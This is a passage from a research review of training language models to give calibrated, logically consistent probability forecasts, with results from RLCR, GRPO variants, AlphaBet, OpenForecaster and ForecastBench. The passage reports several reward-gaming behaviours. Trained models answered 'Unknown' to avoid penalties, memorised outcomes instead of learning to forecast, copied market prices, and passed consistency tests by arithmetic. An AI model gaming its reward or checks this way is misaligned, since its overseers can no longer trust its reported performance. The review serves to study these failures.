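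RLCR may reduce accuracy more on hard problems. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the correctness reward. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the loss was 0.9 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely tend to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lowering it. They therefore applied the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Their method averaged 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and had a slightly lower calibration error (0.128 compared with 0.139).

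A simpler explanation is that RLCR gives too little reward for attempting a hard question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, saw this when they trained a model on open-ended forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. One of their rewards, which they call "only Brier score", has the same formula as RLCR's. The model trained on it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown".

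Chandak and colleagues added a second reward for correctness, which raises the value of that guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without worsening the Brier score. RLCR's guarantee applies to the best possible policy, but training may not reach that policy if better answers earn only slightly more reward.

### How a training algorithm can spoil a proper score

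A proper score can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm changes it. A popular algorithm for reasoning models, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. Each response receives a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the rewards are.
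5. It makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Step 4 keeps the updates a similar size from one question to the next, but it damages a probability forecast. Take an event that is 70% likely and a group of two forecasts, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.05. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast is better by 0.15. On average the honest forecast wins:

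$$0.7 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.15 = -0.01$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so the reward depends only on which forecast was closer to the outcome, not on how much better its Brier score was. The 80% forecast is closer seven times in ten, so training favours it. The same reasoning would favour 90% over 80%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and tested it in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. One used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own probability of yes, and a minimal model that only chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells. They compared standard GRPO with a version that skips step 4 and with two other algorithms,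 RLOO and PPO, that don't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up giving a probability of 0.99 to every category above 50% and 0.01 to every category below it. This barely affected accuracy, because the verdicts stayed the same, but the model no longer distinguished a 60% category from a 95% one.

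Ye and colleagues, who trained the forecasting agent AlphaBet, extended the analysis in October 2026 to questions with any number of outcomes. If $q_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome $k$ happens, GRPO pulls the forecast toward

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

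Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose yes has a true probability of 0.70, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 for yes and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for no, so the target is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875.

The ratio between those spreads is realistic. Forecasts clustered around 75% have Brier scores that vary about three times as much when the answer is no as when it is yes, because the penalty for a miss grows faster as the forecast becomes more extreme. The target also changes as the model's forecasts change. If they reach 87.5%, the ratio of the spreads becomes about 1 to 7, and the new target is 94%. This feedback explains how the minimal model ended up at 0.99.

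The formula doesn't always lead to overconfidence. If the spreads are equal, the target is the true probability. If we swap them, giving 0.3 for yes and 0.1 for no, the target for the same event is about 44%, which is closer to 50% than the true probability is. This can happen when a model starts on the wrong side, for example with forecasts clustered around 25%. Training still raises those forecasts, but less than it should. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also move probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues derive the formula for very large groups of forecasts based on the same evidence. Their own agent's responses in one group may draw on different articles, so the formula is only a guide to how that agent behaves.

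In a more direct experiment, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. These questions often have many possible outcomes, so the Brier score here adds the squared errors for every outcome and runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
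| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Dividing made the forecasts much worse under both rewards. In the first row, part of the gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. With division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were unusable, compared with only three without it. The second row is a cleaner comparison because it has about a dozen unusable answers in each case. Its score with division, 0.779, is worse than the untrained model's 0.731.

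A further analysis compared the forecasts themselves, using only the questions on which both versions gave usable answers. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The forecasts were too extreme, and most of the damage was to reliability, with little change in resolution. Bereket and Leskovec's result from gene experiments therefore also holds for forecasts of world events.

### Models trained on events that have resolved

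Several teams have trained models with proper scores on events whose outcomes the researchers knew but the model did not. Ye and colleagues trained the AlphaBet agent on 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, making 3,965 forecasts in all. Its reward was the Brier score, and the training left out GRPO's division. They tested the agent on later events from two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX.

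| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| With OpenForecaster's training | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| With AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| With AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

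These gains could have come from better research or better use of what the agent found. To separate the two, the researchers gave different models saved sets of articles and didn't let them search for more. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained agent's articles with the trained agent's improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore mainly narrowed the reporting gap described earlier.

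In another version, the agent carried a notebook of its current beliefs, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. It scored slightly worse than the version that started afresh each time (0.630 against 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training never rewarded notebook entries for helping later forecasts. Another possibility is that the agent held too firmly to its earlier beliefs, but they didn't test for that.

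Chandak and colleagues used their double correctness reward to train OpenForecaster, a model based on Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions that language models generated from news articles. It had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions. Its calibration improved on those questions and on general tests of facts and scientific reasoning.

The same recipe did worse in AlphaBet's comparison on Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues point out that the agent did less research than before. Its answer format may also have lowered its score. OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence, so the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. A forecaster with a strong second choice then loses credit for that choice, even if its confidence in the first is perfectly calibrated.

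*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for calibration before and after training. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, with the Brier score as the reward, and tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. One version used GRPO without the division. Another used ReMax, which also doesn't divide and which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

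| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

In early runs with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for GRPO without the division. Some extreme forecasts are justified, but the model trained with standard GRPO also gave exactly 0% to the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. In another case, it wrote in its reasoning that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", and forecast 100% despite this caveat.

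Without the division, the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers reduced this with penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. They also showed the model each question only once, because it otherwise learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast.

The forecasting company Mantic used the same approach, a Brier reward without the division, to train gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, reports that the model's score on questions from a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models of the time. The score is a rescaled log score, on which always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. It combines calibration and resolution, so we can't tell which improved. Mantic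 also notes that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had used general models that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. The effects of ordinary correctness rewards therefore matter even for forecasters that were not trained to predict events.

### Better probabilities without less decisive reasoning

If decisive reasoning itself caused the overconfidence, a model should have to reason more tentatively to fix it. Damani and colleagues tested something close to this. RLCR normally has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. They told the RLCR-trained model to skip the analysis and asked the model trained only on correctness to write one.

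| Training | Uncertainty analysis | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | No | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 |

Asking for an analysis of uncertainty improved calibration a little, but changing the reward improved it far more. The RLCR model was much better calibrated without the analysis than the model trained on correctness was with it. The RLCR model still gave a single answer to each question, and its responses were only slightly longer than the other model's (113 tokens against 92). It had practised writing the analysis during training, though, so this doesn't show that a model could learn calibration without ever reasoning about uncertainty.

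In Bereket and Leskovec's comparison, removing one division from the algorithm cut calibration error on the gene questions by almost 90%, without any instruction to hedge or consider alternatives. Turtel and colleagues penalised their model for failing to explain its answer, and its calibration still improved. In these cases the overconfidence came from the objective or the algorithm, and the researchers could reduce it while still asking for a clear answer or an explanation.

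None of these experiments measured how one-sided the explanations were. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the response that argued for it most strongly gets the highest reward, even if its argument was bad. A proper score corrects for this over many similar events, because the same kind of argument will usually score badly. It corrects less well for rare kinds of events, where the training data may include one surprising success and few of the failures that should balance it.

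## Logical consistency across related questions

Checking whether forecasts are logically consistent doesn't require resolved events, as training on outcomes does. A forecaster can also always become consistent without losing accuracy overall, which isn't true of becoming attached to one story.

### Why inconsistent forecasts always cost something

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a government will fall this year and a 60% chance that it won't. Whatever happens, one forecast will miss by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Forecasts of 50% and 50% would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The second pair *dominates* the first, meaning that it scores better in every outcome, and the forecaster could have known this in advance.

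The same is true of any inconsistent pair. If the two probabilities sum to $1 + e$, subtracting $e/2$ from each lowers their total squared error by $e^2/2$, whether or not the event happens.

A forecaster who believes both 60% figures should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the government falls, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it survives. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome is called a *Dutch book*. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a forecaster is open to a Dutch book if and only if their probabilities are inconsistent.

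Repairing such a pair doesn't push forecasts toward certainty. A 60% chance of survival implies a 40% chance of a fall, so the forecaster has given two estimates of the same event, and the repair averages them. Averaging can't increase the estimates' average distance from 50%. Committing to one theory has no such guarantee, because it improves the forecasts only if the theory is right.

### Consistent but badly calibrated

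A forecaster who says 95% and 5% on every such pair is perfectly consistent. But if the 95% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the summed squared error averages about 0.55, which is worse than for the inconsistent 60% and 60%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a more extreme example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

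Forecasts can also be calibrated but inconsistent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which an event happens half the time. A forecaster always gives the event 0% or 100% and is always right, but gives its negation 50% every time. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair sums to 50% or 150% instead of 100%.

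Calibrated forecasts have to be consistent on average. If a forecaster's probabilities for events and their negations sum to 120% on average, some of those probabilities must be miscalibrated. Kato used this kind of reasoning to test four models on two classification datasets without looking at the right answers. Across the seven final tests, the minimum possible average calibration error ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. A minimum of zero would not have shown that a model was calibrated.

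The negation test is better at finding a lean toward yes than at finding overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster doubles the log-odds of every true probability, a slope $\alpha$ of 0.5. An 80% chance becomes 94% and a 20% chance becomes 6%, so the pair still sums to 100% and passes the test. A test with conditional probabilities can catch this forecaster. If $A$ has an 80% chance, and $B$ has an 80% chance given $A$, the chance of both is 64%. The forecaster reports these three probabilities as 94%, 94% and 76%, but the first two multiply to about 88%.

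### Ten checks and a measure of inconsistency

Much of the later research builds on tests from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their *arbitrage measure* is the profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts. The trader replaces them with consistent ones and earns the improvement in the total log score. For a forecast $p$ of an event and $q$ of its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

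$$V(p,q) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

When two forecasts should add up to 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a value of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but those forecasts give a value of 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined them into sets of related questions, and eight models from the GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families answered each question separately. The researchers tested some of the models both with and without a chain of thought.

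The table lists the ten checks with the correlation, across forecasters, between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
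| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | **0.92** | 0.71 |
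| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| **All checks** | | **0.62** | **0.49** |

The conditional checks were the best predictors of accuracy, possibly because they can catch overconfidence that the negation check misses, though Paleka and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They caution that they had few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on the MMLU general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

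Even good models often failed the consistency checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

### The link between consistency and accuracy in newer models

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in 15 newer models. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with 14 overlapping events for each stock and day. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). Consistency varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large difference in consistency can go with a small difference in accuracy.

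GPT-OSS-120B, the most closely studied model, gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation explained little of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks made it less consistent. One of the most harmful was a user's note that their gut feeling was "around 70%".

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested current models on questions with exactly computable answers, such as whether a claim is true given reports from sources with known track records. Each model gave a direct probability and, in separate conversations, the component probabilities needed to calculate the answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

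Within each of the seven models, larger inconsistencies correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the most consistent models still made errors that checking their consistency wouldn't reveal. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times the average gap between its direct and calculated answers.

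### What happened when researchers forced consistency

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which generates related questions, asks a model for a probability on each, and returns the trader's corrected forecast for the original question. The procedure can be repeated, and the table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds.

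| Check used for the correction | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved results on the checks it targeted but did not reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy. Correcting for negation roughly doubled the violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence corrections improved the Brier score slightly. The paraphrase correction averages forecasts for several wordings of a question, so its gain may come from the averaging.

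These results are compatible with the correlation. A model with good information about an election can give probabilities that are both accurate and consistent, because they all draw on the same information. Making another model's probabilities consistent doesn't add that information. A forecaster can even pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

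The results don't contradict the dominance argument either, because that argument concerns the total score on all the related questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 70% and its negation 50%, and the repair changes these to 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error on the negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The total error falls by 0.02, but a researcher who scores only the original question, as in the ArbitrageForecaster experiment, sees only the increase in error.

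Models may also be worse at forecasting the negated version of a question. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Both versions cover the same events, so a consistent forecaster would score the same on each. Mixing the negated forecast into the original one can therefore add error.

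The guaranteed gain in accuracy is small. Correcting a pair of probabilities that sum to 110% lowers their total squared error by 0.005, or 0.0025 per forecast.

### Training models to be consistent

Training on real outcomes can improve consistency even without a reward for consistency. Chandak and colleagues ran most of Paleka's checks on OpenForecaster, the model they trained on questions generated from news. Total arbitrage violations fell by 15% after training, and violations of the "and" check fell by 75%. Violations of the negation check rose by 46%, even though the model's calibration improved.

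Yuan and colleagues rewarded consistency directly:

1. For each question from ForecastBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, including the negation, rival outcomes, and easier or harder versions such as winning an election by at least 1% or 5%.
2. GPT-5.1 searched the web, forecast each question separately and explained its forecasts.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the forecasts and explanations and produced new probabilities.

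They trained the smaller model to minimise its forecasts' Brier score, inconsistency, and distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, giving the three about equal weight. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts on 1,587 test questions released between May and July 2026. The last column covers probabilities that should sum to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
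|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

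The full method improved both accuracy and consistency, but the penalty for inconsistency doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the Brier score was about the same without it. Removing GPT-5.1's explanations worsened the score much more, which suggests that the smaller model improved the forecasts by weighing the evidence in those explanations. The penalty did make the forecasts more consistent without a significant loss of accuracy. The study reports Brier scores without separating calibration from resolution, so its results don't show whether calibration improved.

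The last row shows that a model can satisfy the rules when it sees all the questions together without forecasting more accurately. GPT-5.1 made its probabilities add up perfectly, but its forecasts became less accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also found that GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that models can pass this kind of test by simple arithmetic.

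Other proposals would build consistency into training without using outcomes. Andrews suggests penalising a model by the largest profit a Dutch book could guarantee against it, but stresses that consistency alone isn't enough and that the penalty should only supplement other training signals. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) trains a model to make its short-run predictions match its long-run ones, and proves that doing this well enough makes the model's beliefs approximately a martingale. A model that never changes a wrong forecast also has this property.

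### Whether calibration improves

There is little direct evidence that making forecasts consistent improves their calibration. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) looked at the reverse effect in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* and found that common methods of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged. Models gave the logically easier of two questions lower confidence 31% of the time.

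The clearest improvement in calibration comes from questions with known answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes a method that has a model invent rivals to its own answer, asks for its confidence in each answer separately, and rescales the results. For example, if a model gives its own answer 90% and two incompatible rivals 60% and 30%, the total is 180%, so dividing by the total reduces the 90% to 50%. This method produced better calibration than showing the model all the answers together. It assumes that a model is easily swayed on unfamiliar topics, so high confidence in one answer means less if the model is also confident in the rivals.

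Forecasters should be careful about copying this method, because the result depends on which alternatives they list. Rescaling did not restore the accuracy of Tetlock's experts after they rated detailed scenarios for Canada.

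## How AI forecasters have done in live tournaments

Many of the forecasting experiments described so far used *backtesting*, which means asking models about events that have already happened. A model can do well in a backtest without predicting anything if it already has access to the answer. Live tournaments avoid this problem by asking about future events. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with elite human forecasters in two of them, ForecastBench and a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus.

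### How answers leak into backtests

A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. Researchers can guard against this by choosing questions that resolved after the training data ended, but an agent that searches the web may still find the answer. For example, a news site may have updated an old article, or a search engine may show the wrong date for a page.

Leaked information can hide a model's overconfidence in a backtest. Suppose a model gives its favoured outcome a 95% probability on every question and would be right 80% of the time in live forecasting. If the leaks let it correct three quarters of its mistakes, it will be right 95% of the time in the backtest and look perfectly calibrated.

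FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a subtler problem with its backtest. The training data for the models on its leaderboard ends anywhere from June 2025 to May 2026. Claude Opus 5's data ends closer to the dates of the questions, so it includes more news from spring 2026 than older models' data. Claude Opus 5 may therefore search more precisely, even if its training data includes none of the outcomes.

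Before the spring 2026 results came in, Metaculus' *FutureEval* noted that outside claims of AI matching the best human forecasters all rested on backtests, and that nobody had reproduced them in live tests. Live testing is slower because researchers have to wait for the events, and they can't rerun a test under the same conditions because the web keeps changing.

### ForecastBench's questions and scores

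AI systems on ForecastBench answer 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, with deadlines from a week to ten years away. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of political violence. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain month than its recent average. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

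The benchmark has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for single models given a simple prompt and no tools. On the tournament leaderboard, developers can add search, train models further or combine several models. The tournament prompts also include the market price for each market question, from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ordinary Brier scores would favor those who got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. ForecastBench subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. If the market price was 80%, a forecaster said 90% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.01 −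 0.04 = −0.03. If the event didn't happen, it is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, then adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which makes the result look like a normal Brier score $B$. Since March 2026 it has published the scores as a *Brier Index*:

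$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

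The institute then opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by early 2026, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not find a difference, but they do not show that there is none. The institute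 says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers the July result more significant, because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favour a forecaster that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates.

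| Date | Questions | Best AI system | Superforecasters | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | 0.101 | 0.081 | Adjusted Brier (lower is better) |
| April 2026 | Market | 75.8 | 80.3 | Brier Index (higher is better) |
| August 2026 | Market | 76.6 | 75.6 | Brier Index (higher is better) |

The superforecasters did as well in August as in April. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of ForecastBench's data, their adjusted score on market questions stayed at −0.0173 throughout. Their published index fell because the pool of questions had become harder and the institute adds the pool's average difficulty to every score. Scores can therefore be compared within a row of the table but not across dates.

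### The disputed human baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't taken part since. They and the recent AI systems answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. According to Dominus, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and these determine half of their overall score.

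Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the study didn't show superforecasters at their best, because they had to answer many questions in little time, without working in teams or updating their forecasts as news came in. Teamwork and frequent updating were among the strongest correlates of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so this objection has some merit. Developers have also had two years to study the formats and data sources of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

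The comparison favours the humans in one respect. It sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October update. This applies less to the leading entries of 2026, because xAI averaged eight forecasts from Grok and Cassi combined several models.

Good Judgment also disputes that market questions test judgment. In July, its *Not So Fast* cited two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Sports and climate databases help a lot with such questions, so the split between market and dataset questions doesn't cleanly separate judgment from data lookup.

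The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and *quantile questions*, in which forecasters give the value that a quantity has, say, a 10% chance of falling below. On 19 November, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions, the kind Cochrane expected hedgehogs to do well on.

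### Forecasting or copying the market

A system that sees the market price can score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact market price. This explains how a model from February 2025 could outscore several newer ones on market questions. Its score is weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be without the price, because a model that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated however training has affected its own calibration.

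Cassi's system uses market prices more selectively. It makes a forecast first, then compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

Dominus measured how much the market price helps models by comparing ForecastBench's own baseline runs, which cover the same questions with and without the price. The models' median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the typical model made its forecast worse by adjusting the price.

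Most of the other entries also failed to improve on the market. Dominus tested 527 of them and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, while none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The adjusted scores use the price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The due-date price was about ten days newer and more accurate, so an entry that exactly copied the older price could count as losing to the market. Comparing entries with the older price is fairer, but 75% of those on the published leaderboard still did no better than it.

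Cassi's system had the strongest result, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), followed by the superforecasters with −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Both intervals are below zero if we treat each as a single test, which is reasonable because other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis. If the result holds up, Cassi's system added information that the market price didn't contain. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

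These scores are also a poor test of how forecasters handle real uncertainty, because about half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in a backtest starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one of the decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment counts this as a success for the superforecasters. But a forecast of 90% for an event that happens adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, and one correct forecast of 100% can't show whether 100% was justified.

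### Metaculus's tournaments for bots and professionals

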